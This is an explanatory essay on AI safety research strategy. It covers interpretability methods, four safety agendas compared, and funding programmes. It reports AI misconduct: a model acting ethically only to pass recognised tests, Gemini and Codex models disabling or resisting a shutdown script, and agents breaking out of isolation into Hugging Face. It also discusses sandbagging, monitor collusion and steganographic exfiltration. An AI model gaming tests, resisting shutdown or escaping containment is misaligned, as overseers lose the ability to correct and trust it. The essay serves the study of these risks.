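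Autoencoders did better at finding things nobody was looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whom the team supervised, were studying hallucination when they found features that seemed to depend on whether the model could recall any facts about a person or place. By adjusting these features, they could make the model invent an answer to a question it couldn't answer, or respond "I don't know" to an easy one. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for should build a dataset for it instead of using an autoencoder. It moved most of its effort away from autoencoders because it thought the field was putting too much work into them.

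Nanda had given up on full reverse-engineering by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to the podcast's summary, he hoped instead that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough if other techniques filled the gaps.

### A goal and a task that stands in for it

The team's new procedure starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to advanced AI going well. The goal usually concerns models that don't exist yet, so researchers also pick a proxy task, which they can attempt on a current model and check objectively. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

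| Stepping-stone goal | Proxy task |
| --- | --- |
| Stop future models acting differently in tests | Suppress test-aware behaviour in a current model |
| Find hidden goals in future models | Give a model a known hidden goal, and have researchers who don't know it try to find it |
| Detect deception by future models | Catch current models lying in ordinary use, for example about faked test results |
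| Control fine-tuning when the data contains a misleading cue | Train on data where every example has the cue, and stop the model learning it without editing the data |

The first row comes from work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. Its misalignment score rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

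DeepMind's team divides projects into focused and exploratory ones. In a focused project, researchers choose the goal and proxy task early, then try methods until one works. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked this way on the project in the last row of the table. After several ideas failed, they found they could remove the directions in the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept. The same method can prevent emergent misalignment.

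In an exploratory project, researchers pick a setting likely to matter for future systems, then follow their curiosity for a fixed time. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. At the end, the researchers have to find a proxy task that confirms their insight, though they may design it to fit what they found. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a certain change, but the prediction shouldn't be about features or other interpretability concepts. If they can't find a task, the team advises them to stop or to extend the time once.

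Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, for example, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from, token by token. The big differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to correct itself. Given the word "Wait", the base model could carry on fairly well. Perhaps it could already backtrack and only had to learn when. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

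In both kinds of project, the team tries the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutdown came first, it always complied. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.)

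### Why this isn't working back from an argument

DeepMind's researchers choose the goal first, as in backward chaining, but their reasoning stops much sooner. They only have to believe that reaching the goal would help, whereas a team working back from a safety claim has to show that the claim's premises together support it.

In the coding assistant example, building a good deception detector is a reasonable goal because it would make the assistant safer. But a team that worked only on the detector would have no particular reason to notice that nobody had compared the assistant's ability to sabotage with the red team's. They would see that this comparison was missing if they wrote out the safety argument.

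One advantage of the looser procedure is that a deception detector could support several safety arguments, so the work stays useful if one of them fails. Another is that researchers can start without a detailed argument. Few arguments about advanced AI are detailed enough to guide an interpretability researcher's next step, and waiting for one could take years. The team also picks problems that suit its existing skills, which makes its method partly bottom-up.

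Writing a safety case for Sonnet 4.5 would mainly have raised the standard of proof. A safety case based on tests depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in ordinary use, and the jump from 0% to 8% is evidence against that. But the direction that Lindsey's team subtracted might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused the bad behaviour. DeepMind's team mentions this possibility but doubts it happened. A developer who wanted to rely on the corrected tests for approval would have to rule it out.

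### The case for full understanding

Days after DeepMind's post, Leo Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should keep trying to understand networks completely. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements, each of which gives one small and possibly misleading clue. Programmers who open a debugger often discover several wrong assumptions at once. Looking inside matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming. He also thinks developers who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on later models.

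Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, but he would measure understanding directly. Researchers can propose a circuit, the small part of a network that they think produces some behaviour, and then disable the rest of the network. If the behaviour remains, they have good evidence that the circuit is sufficient to produce it.

His evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. A well-known 2022 study explained how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels, and it left out another main type of component. Gao and his colleagues train models in which most connections are zero, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity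 in these models with about six channels and neurons. Their test was also slightly stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over general training text rather than over examples of the task.

The comparison favours the newer work because Gao's team built models designed to be easy to read, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. Gao acknowledges this, and guesses that his techniques will extend to existing models. Even in the sparse models, neurons picked at random are generally much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. He hopes for an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. He also concedes that every current technique still scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far.

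One critic in the comments thought full understanding was unattainable. A model absorbs more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind, and to be certain about one behaviour you would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network affects it. When researchers disable one component, others may also take over its function. Another commenter defended the goal of full understanding because simpler detectors are inherently limited, since training a model against a detector gives the model an incentive to hide from it.

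DeepMind's team doesn't want reverse-engineering to stop, but wants to judge it by results on outside tasks, which Gao's measures don't provide. A perfect circuit for choosing between Mary and John might not help anyone tell whether a model is scheming. But a tool that can detect scheming may first have to go through a stage where it only works on Mary and John, and a funder who insisted on useful tasks from the start would probably cancel it at that stage.

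### Breakthroughs nobody planned

Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind the change in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He thinks important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change (an account of how the work will lead to a good outcome) in advance for the biggest ones. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted what mechanics would do for the world.

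Ngo also listed safety cases among several kinds of work that don't even aim to solve misalignment. He complained that most of the field seemed to be trying to write persuasive memos for politicians, though he considered DeepMind's approach more principled than the items on his list. His criticism is fair for a safety case that a company writes only to get permission, but less fair for the debate sketch, which still needs, among other things, theorems about how to train an honest agent. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work, so people who think it can succeed should lean towards it.

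Another commenter largely accepted Ngo's account of discovery but found it worrying, because the same curiosity drove AI progress until recently and so helped create the danger. On this view, even safety researchers can do harm if they follow their interests without thinking strategically. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning took over when the field set that aside for goals that were easier to measure. Both only sketched the history, but the worry does apply to interpretability, since a company could use a good explanation of how models reason to make them more capable as well as safer.

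David Bau replied to DeepMind with a story about Galileo in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In 1609 Galileo raised the magnification of the Dutch spyglass from three-fold to twenty-fold, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because he could now spot ships hours earlier. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. When a reader objected that Galileo had been wrestling with the great scientific questions of his day, Bau agreed and revised the story. Galileo cared whether Copernicus was right, and moons orbiting Jupiter were evidence that not everything orbits the Earth. The revised story is close to what DeepMind recommends for exploratory projects.

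DeepMind's team acknowledges that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team argues that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

DeepMind's leading example of a focused project, the work on Sonnet 4.5, doesn't entirely support this. It started when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. The model then blackmailed people more often in tests. Lindsey usually follows his curiosity and looks for an objective task only at the end of a project. Researchers on one project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that might help models resist jailbreaks. A two-week limit with one extension could have ended that project too early. DeepMind's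 team thinks Lindsey can work with looser rules because he has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find.

### When the proxy drifts

Proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people aim for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports DeepMind's change of method, warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from its North Star.

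Some of this happens even when nobody games the task. Suppose each method's score is its true usefulness plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve. On average, true usefulness accounts for a fraction *V*/(*V* + *E*) of the winning method's lead over the mean score, where *V* is the variance of true usefulness and *E* is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, half of the lead comes from error. Trying more methods raises the winning score but doesn't increase that fraction.

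It is worse when a method succeeds for a reason that won't last. DeepMind's team imagines a lie detector that only catches models that write things like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such models but miss a model that lies strategically. The hidden-goal task in the table has a similar flaw because the researchers had access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Anthropic's original tests of Sonnet 4.5 had also become a poor proxy, measuring whether the model recognised a test instead of measuring its alignment.

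A commenter on the post expected the same to happen with prefill attacks, in which researchers write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. These attacks work on current models, perhaps because the models aren't checking for them. The commenter suggested training a model to expect such attacks and seeing which methods still work. A member of DeepMind's team replied that an artificial model is fine for testing a specific prediction, but that open-ended exploration of it is unlikely to reveal much of use.

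*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the focus on task scores leaves too little room for understanding. Interpretability methods take more work than black-box ones but have to beat them on the same tasks, so researchers keep the methods that score well, whether or not they explain anything. Something like this happened to sparse autoencoders, although one of the tasks they lost on was one where the researchers had expected understanding to help.

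DeepMind suggests that researchers keep asking how the task could diverge from the goal, and change the task when it does. A written safety argument would make it easier for outsiders to check whether the two match. The argument for the lie detector, for example, needs the premise that a method which catches careless lies will also catch careful ones. If the argument lists that premise separately, a reviewer can see that no evidence has been given for it.

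### Training an assistant to understand the model

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which appeared later that December, tries to combine the two positions by training an AI assistant to do the interpreting. Its example, the Predictive Concept Decoder, consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and the decoder receives only this list and predicts what the model will write. Researchers train the pair on a large amount of web text, then teach it to answer questions about the model.

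The prediction task provides the sort of objective score that DeepMind wants. To do very well at it, the assistant would have to capture much of the model's internal structure, as Gao wants, though the full understanding might exist only in the assistant. The assistant should also improve with more data and computing power.

But a high score on ordinary web text mostly reflects common behaviour, whereas a scheming model might misbehave only once in a million answers. The assistant might also make things up, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* says the same of a related tool that puts activations into words. One commenter still thought safety cases based on this kind of bottleneck were very promising, for much the same reasons as safety cases based on reading a model's chain of thought. Such a case would need the premise that nothing dangerous gets past the list of readable concepts,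 and that premise is specific enough for a team to work back from.

### What had come of it by 2026

In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar reported on what DeepMind's interpretability team had done since its "primarily negative" results with sparse autoencoders. The team had helped put probes into production to limit misuse of Gemini, and had published some of what it learned. It had also built agents that compare two versions of a model to show safety researchers how a new technique changed the model's behaviour. Several other projects at the company had already used these agents. The team still did some work on autoencoders, releasing a new set for outside researchers to use on Gemma 3, one of Google's open models.

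The production probes are probably the best evidence that the new method led to something useful. Adding them meant changing many parts of Google's infrastructure, which the company had little reason to do for a tool that didn't work. But Shah and Farquhar are describing their own group's work, and they give no figures for how much misuse the probes catch.

The same month, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reported a result closer to what Gao and Bau had hoped for. Its question came from neuroscience. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, your brain adjusts your posture without your noticing, but you can describe a plan to go shopping, control it and reason with it. One theory is that you can do this with information when it enters a shared "workspace" that many parts of the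 brain can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in language models, without taking a position on whether models have experiences.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation *h* affects the final layer's activation *h*′ at the same position or a later one, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

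*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the activation tends to make the model say, rather than its effect in one prompt. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

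Gurnee and colleagues searched only for activations that the model could put into words. They were surprised to find that the model also used these activations to reason. When they suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

They then applied the lens to safety. During alignment tests, it sometimes detected words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those concepts could expose hidden malicious tendencies. In a model whose training had made it prone to writing malicious code, it detected "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and removing the ethical concepts from its activations largely undid the improvement.

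The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model's layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which gives some independent support for the tool but not for the safety findings. A developer couldn't yet treat a reading that shows no sign of plotting as proof that a model isn't plotting, because the lens can't read most of the model's processing.

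### Judging the methods without a control group

The change at DeepMind is a poor experiment, because the team judged its own results and no similar team kept the old approach with the same budget. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says a few case studies influenced his thinking. Models also changed over the same period. Before 2025 they showed only minor signs of recognising tests, so a team that adopted proxy tasks in 2023 couldn't have worked on test recognition in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had also spent years learning to manipulate activations while pursuing reverse-engineering, which may explain some of their later success.

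There is better evidence that outside tasks help a team decide when to stop. The same researchers learned little from months of improving autoencoders' reconstructions, and much more from trying autoencoders on practical problems. Better models or different staff can't easily explain that difference. The tests may have undervalued autoencoders as a step towards something else, but they showed that one of the team's main hopes for them was wrong.

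The evidence about how to start a project is much weaker. The Sonnet 4.5 work and the Jacobian lens work both seem to have begun with an open question, while Casademunt and Juang began with a goal. In all three projects, the researchers tested their ideas on a model's behaviour before they finished. All three projects also succeeded, and neither company has published a count of its failed explorations.

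Nobody in this dispute started from a complete safety argument, so it provides little evidence about backward chaining in the full sense. But UK AISI's debate sketch already contains a goal that interpretability researchers could adopt, finding evidence that a model isn't exploration hacking. As a proxy task, a team could spend two weeks trying to use activations to tell ordinary models from the ones that Jang and colleagues trained to resist reinforcement learning. The team would know in advance which part of the safety argument a good result might support.

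## What four published AI safety agendas include and omit

The debate sketch's research list includes work on complexity theory, learning theory and human judgement, but nothing on how AI affects the people who use it. Comparing this list with ones that people drew up in other ways helps show which omissions matter.

### Who wrote the lists, and why

UK AISI's alignment team derived its 14 problems from the debate sketch and published them in May 2025, hoping that outside specialists would work on them. The team started with honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, honest systems could help with other alignment research without sabotaging it, and honesty is easier to define than the rest of alignment. These reasons also explain much of what the list leaves out.

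Anthropic compiled *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also from 2025, by asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they considered important and sorting the answers into categories. The paper is meant for researchers elsewhere who want to know what developers would find useful. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and warns that it isn't comprehensive, so it may also care about problems that aren't listed.

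*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the outcome of a much larger consultation organised by Singapore. The writers drafted a list of research priorities from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 29 governments, and from other people's priorities. They then revised it over several rounds of comments and a two-day meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies, government institutes and universities. The list is meant to guide research funding, standards and international cooperation. Because the writers sought "points of broad consensus", they probably favoured problems that nobody objects to over risky bets that a few people consider essential.

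Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists current work to help people find their way around the field. Its compilers went through a year of alignment papers, forum posts and tweets, then spent about two hours on each entry. A typical entry explains how the work is supposed to help, who does and funds it, and roughly how many people work on it full time. The compilers say they are specialists in almost none of it. They leave out misuse and policy, and acknowledge that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about.

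### Eight problems compared

In the table below, "named" means the document mentions the problem. "Specified" means it also describes something a researcher could start on, such as an experiment or a precise statement of what a solution must do.

| Research problem | UK AISI | Anthropic | Casper and Mindermann | Arb Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration guarantees | Specified | Absent | Absent | Named |
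| Systematic error in human judges | Specified | Specified | Named | Named |
| A model's freedom to choose among good answers | Specified | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Secure evaluation infrastructure | Absent | Named | Specified | Absent |
| Keeping an agent inside its test environment | Absent | Named | Named | Named |
| Coordination between agents | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Unexpected generalisation from training | Named | Specified | Named | Named |
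| Effects on society | Absent | Named | Specified | Named |

Several of these marks depend on a few words. UK AISI is marked "named" for coordination because it mentions that vague requests can "leave room for collusion", and Anthropic because it warns that a monitor and the model it watches might be "colluding". Casper and Mindermann discuss interactions between agents at much greater length, but they are also marked "named" because the method they propose, "a mix of theory, simulation, adversarial attacks, and field tests", would fit almost any project.

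On secure evaluation, Anthropic says only that tests of weapons-related abilities belong in "secured labs". It mentions effects on society mainly as a reason for capability tests to track "real-world impact". Arb Research mentions exploration hacking only in the title of a paper it lists. Arb Research gets no "specified" marks because it summarises other people's work and leaves the details to about 800 links.

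UK AISI's mark on generalisation is the hardest to settle. The team wants to study "long-horizon generalisation", which is vague, but it also asks what change in the training data would produce a given change in behaviour. A more generous reader could count that question as specified.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The rows over-represent problems on which the documents differ, so adding up the marks would mean little. Fourteen months separate the earliest dated list from the latest, and Casper and Mindermann could respond to incidents that happened after UK AISI wrote its list. Casper and Mindermann's two "absent" marks refer to the chapters on assessing, building and controlling AI systems, where those problems would belong. UK AISI's alignment team is only one part of an institute with a wider research agenda, so it can reasonably leave some problems to colleagues.

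The table has only one document for each method, so readers can't tell whether a difference comes from the method or from the people using it. The documents also aren't independent, because staff from UK AISI and Anthropic contributed to the Singapore consultation, and Arb Research includes the alignment team's own work in its census. The table is therefore more useful for finding particular omissions than for ranking the methods.

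### Problems that only the derived list specifies

The agendas differ most clearly in the rows on exploration guarantees and on the choice among good answers. Both problems are easy to overlook until someone asks what must be true for a particular kind of training to produce a safe system.

Casper and Mindermann do cover sandbagging (a model hiding an ability during a test), which is closely related to exploration hacking. But a developer who could detect all sandbagging would still not know whether training had reached the behaviour it was supposed to reward. The debate sketch depends on knowing this, so the team had to write the question down.

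Few people had taken up the team's problems by the end of 2025. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 10 people work full time on "asymptotic guarantees", the sort of proof the team wants, which would show that a training process produces the right behaviour given enough data, time and computing power. Its entry on the topic lists UK AISI as the only funder, and three of the four publications listed come from the alignment team. But the end of 2025 was only seven months after the team published its agenda, and new grants take longer than that to produce papers.

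Systematic human error differs because Anthropic's researchers specified it without a safety case sketch. They compare the problem to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and may learn to write answers that get high marks even when the student knows they are wrong.

Let *R* be the reward that human judges give and *R*\* the reward that a perfectly accurate judge would give. Suppose, for example, that the judges always pass a mathematical proof if it cites a famous theorem. For a wrong proof with such a citation, *R* is 1 and *R*\* is 0. A model that can predict *R* − *R*\* can identify where the judges go wrong, and training on *R* rewards it for adding citations instead of fixing its proofs. Anthropic wants methods that use the model itself to build a better reward, *R*′, that is closer to *R*\*. It suggests developing these methods in artificial settings where researchers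 already know *R*\*.

In the alignment team's version, the problem is to find debate rules that still work despite such errors, so a solution would support an identifiable premise of the debate argument. Anthropic's version doesn't depend on debate, so work on it would keep more of its value if debate failed. Good researchers can evidently find a central problem without a written argument. The argument is more useful for working out what a solution would contribute.

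Anthropic's agenda, which was chosen by judgement, also covers generalisation better than the debate sketch, which was derived from safety claims. Anthropic asks whether a model's personality and writing style could have "wide-ranging indirect effects" on its behaviour, including in situations where safety is at stake. It proposes creating several models with similar abilities but different personas, either through examples in the prompt or by training on synthetic data, and comparing how they behave in new situations. Emergent misalignment raises a similar question. The debate sketch's claim about deployment covers new kinds of work that arrive after training, but not whether one kind of training changes the model's behaviour everywhere else.

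### Problems that only the broad lists cover

Casper and Mindermann cover many harms that don't require a model to scheme. They describe chatbots that confirm vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, image generators that produce sexual deepfakes of real people, and models that help criminals attack computers. They also explain how to study some of these harms. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers compare how well two groups of people do a task, one with access to an AI system and one without. Other researchers analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it.

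Their chapter on secure evaluation infrastructure addresses an obstacle to outside testing. Developers don't want to hand over their models, and testers don't want developers to prepare the models for particular questions. Ideally, testing would be double-blind, so the tester couldn't copy the model's parameters and the developer couldn't see which tests were run. Casper and Mindermann consider such systems possible, but nobody has settled how much access each kind of test needs, and much of the engineering is unfinished. Any safety case that relies on outside testers would benefit from this work.

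UK AISI's team omitted these problems because it started from a claim about an honest research agent in a sealed datacentre. Someone could derive some of them from a different claim, such as the claim that publishing a model's weights will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public, so this claim depends on the premise that users can't restore dangerous knowledge that the developer kept out or removed.

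The evidence for that premise is mixed. Casper and Mindermann cite a study in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as methods applied after pretraining did. They also report that the best methods for removing knowledge from a finished model withstand only several hundred steps of deliberate retraining. An obvious next project is to estimate how much retraining a determined attacker could carry out, then test whether filtering withstands that much. Broad lists can therefore be a good source of claims to work back from, even when they don't include that step.

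These agendas are less helpful to a funder who can afford only three projects. Casper and Mindermann set out priorities in seven policy areas, each with several lines of research, but don't say which area should lose funding if there isn't enough for all of them. Governments and competing companies would find it hard to agree on which area to cut.

A broad group can still raise doubts that a derived list omits. Casper and Mindermann warn that scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate, isn't uniquely valuable for safety, because developers could also use it to build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor. The alignment team's list started from debate, so it has no project on this. Working back from a plan is a good way to find out what it needs, but someone else may have to ask whether carrying it out would make things worse.

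### Work that no safety argument called for

Most of the work in the census didn't come from a safety case. Arb Research gives most entries a "theory of change", usually a few sentences on how the work might help, which is much less than an argument that a particular system is safe. Its staffing estimates are rough and its categories overlap, but the differences in staffing are large.

| Area of work | Estimated full-time staff |
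| --- | --- |
| Training models towards better outputs ("iterative alignment") | Over 500 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 |
| Strange model behaviour ("model psychopathology") | 5–20 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 |

Research on strange behaviour is the clearest case of people following their interests. It includes glitch tokens, odd fragments of text that make a model malfunction, and the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" can't work out that B is A. Arb Research puts it in a section on model psychology, which it calls a "bottom-up set of things people happen to be doing". Emergent misalignment, in the same section, was discovered by accident. Within a year it had more than $1 million in funding and, even on the lowest estimate, at least as many people working on it as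 on asymptotic guarantees. It gave researchers a striking result they could reproduce and vary, which probably attracts people faster than a clearly stated gap in an argument.

Work on sparse autoencoders also continued after some of the reasons for it had weakened. The census lists 44 publications on this family of methods, although Google DeepMind's interpretability team had by then moved most of its effort elsewhere. Some researchers who continued this work may have good reasons to disagree with DeepMind. But if they had written down which safety claim the work supported, outsiders could judge how much DeepMind's disappointing results should matter to it.

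Iterative alignment is a more important example because many people do it. Companies train their models this way to make products that behave well, and they would do so even if nobody had a theory of how it leads to safe superhuman AI. Arb Research reconstructs such a theory as a series of about ten assumptions. One is that deceiving people would be hard for a model without practice. Another is that training a model to do what people want will also stop it from doing what they don't want.

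Researchers could treat each of these assumptions as a premise and look for evidence. Emergent misalignment already provides some evidence on the second. It shows that the effects of training on one task can spread to unrelated behaviour, as the assumption requires, but also that bad habits can spread this way. A useful experiment would be to train a model to behave well on ordinary tasks, then measure whether it also refuses to sabotage work in settings not covered in training.

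Non-specialists reconstructed these assumptions, and the developers might reject several of them. That would also be informative, because the developers would then have to say what they rely on instead. A funder who wants more research derived from safety claims could reasonably start with the method developers already use, as well as with debate.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, which was outside their test. A research list could have prepared people for this by including either the possibility that isolation might fail or the study of coordination between agents.

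UK AISI's list does neither. It mentions collusion, but there it means a model hiding something in its choice among good answers, which has little to do with agents sending each other messages. A year before the incident, the debate sketch had already stated the two relevant assumptions, that the datacentre is secure and that separate runs do not coordinate. It would have been easy to turn these into research projects, one trying to break out of the datacentre and the other checking whether separate runs could pass messages to each other.

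Anthropic came closer to covering coordination, since it wants research on monitors that might collude with the models they watch. For isolation, it describes using "restricted environments" and safeguards that a model isn't capable of getting around, but the research it suggests is mostly about monitoring what models do inside those environments. Better monitoring might have caught the agents sooner, but it would not have shown in advance that they could get out.

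Arb Research also names both problems. It attaches a stock phrase, "A boxed AGI might exfiltrate itself by steganography, spearphishing", to at least eight of its entries. (AGI is AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and steganography is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text.) Most of those entries cover work on the model rather than the box, such as reading the model's reasoning or removing dangerous knowledge from it. An exception is a proposal for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI take only actions it could prove were safe. Arb's census leaves out automated cybersecurity and high-security datacentres, so it may be missing some of the most relevant work. Arb estimates that 20 to 25 people work on the alignment of multiple AI systems.

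Casper and Mindermann's agenda did best of the four, though its relevant material is scattered. They recommend sandboxing, adversarial tests of several agents working together, and research into mathematical proofs that containment measures have particular safety properties, though they concede that such proofs aren't yet practical for the most advanced systems. They also warn that failures involving several agents often appear unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But their chapter on secure evaluation infrastructure, where a reader might first look for help with this incident, covers protecting the developer's secrets from the tester and omits protecting everyone else from the model during a test.

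None of the four agendas specified a project to find out whether a group of agents under test could communicate and escape. The agenda that did best is also by far the longest, and a long enough list will include almost any problem that later occurs. The results also depend on which incident is used as the test. If it had been a wave of sexual deepfakes, only Casper and Mindermann would have had a research programme for it, and if a developer had discovered exploration hacking in a released model, UK AISI would have looked prescient.

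It is also possible that OpenAI didn't need more research. Casper and Mindermann argue that developers could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents with established methods such as red-teaming and monitoring. They therefore want research into why organisations fail to apply the safeguards they already have. It is hard to arrive at that question from a safety argument that assumes the developer is careful, as the debate sketch does. A team would have to add the premise that the company will build and run the system as the argument describes, and then ask what evidence supports it.

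## Dividing a budget between the methods and revising the agenda

Each way of choosing research misses problems that another finds, so most funders will want to pay for both projects derived from a safety argument and work outside it. They then have to decide how to split the money and when to revise the list of derived projects.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, two months after its alignment team published the 14 problems from the debate sketch, UK AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* set two broad challenges for the fund instead of asking for proposals on those 14 problems. The first was how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and the second was how to design systems that don't try to. It then listed questions under these challenges for each academic discipline, so an economist or a complexity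 theorist could go straight to the relevant part.

The derived list still had a lot of influence. In its launch post for The Alignment Project, the team acknowledged that many of the questions were about debate and similar methods because it had worked on those, and asked readers not to take the extra detail as a sign of importance. It also offered to fund work on problems it hadn't listed and suggested looking for ideas in other organisations' lists.

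Applicants had six weeks to apply. The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* then allowed one week for the first assessment, a short time for the more than 800 applications that arrived. They came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026, about one for every 13 applications. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

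Reviewers first assessed each proposal's relevance, feasibility, innovation and actionability, and the ability of the team. A proposal could be relevant because it filled a gap in a safety argument, but it could also qualify on much weaker grounds. Of the three projects UK AISI chose to describe, one applies the economics of incentives and information to AI, including what a system should remember or forget. Another, at Stanford, tests an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the result of training easier to predict. The debate argument depends on training reaching a particular equilibrium, so the Stanford project could eventually support that argument, but UK AISI presents the project as work on predictability in general.

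The third is an alternative to debate. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the British government promised a second round that summer. But by August, UK AISI said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

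The first round's call, organised by discipline, attracted far more proposals than the fund could pay for, but grants of up to £1 million would probably attract applicants in any format. It is too early to tell whether the projects will fill any gaps. UK AISI has published the full list of awards, so somebody could sort them now by whether they address listed or unlisted problems, then check in a few years which group had changed more safety arguments.

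The missing second round is little evidence about the method either, because UK AISI gave no reason for it. Several members of the alignment team left in 2026 to found Resolution, and their departure may or may not be connected. But anyone who planned to revise the agenda using the first round's results can no longer count on a second round to fund the new questions. Sweden's nuclear waste programme avoids this problem because the law requires a new research plan every three years.

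### A programme that lost its product

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, designed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme by working back from a product. ARIA planned a secure facility that would contain a powerful AI system and use it to produce narrower AI applications, each with a mathematical guarantee that it would be safe in its intended use. A "gatekeeper" would check the guarantees. The programme began in 2024, and by May 2026 ARIA had changed most of the plan.

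| Part of the original plan | What ARIA did | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical tools for modelling systems and proving that they are safe | Expanded it, adding most or all of the £18m below | The next generation of AI models could use the tools directly |
| £18m for one organisation to train AI to use the tools | Cancelled it | Ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities |
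| Applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials | Cancelled the next funding round and moved to cybersecurity | Powerful AI had spread faster than expected, and security was urgent |
| International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Turned to making society more resilient | Agreement in time had become less likely |

The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, described the £18 million decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). For a year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues he would probably choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but quickly agreed.

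Stopping seems to have been right, and few public funders would have done it so quickly. But ARIA had already set aside money for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. If the 2024 plan had specified how capable general-purpose models would need to be to make the specialised training unnecessary, ARIA might have stopped before the teams started.

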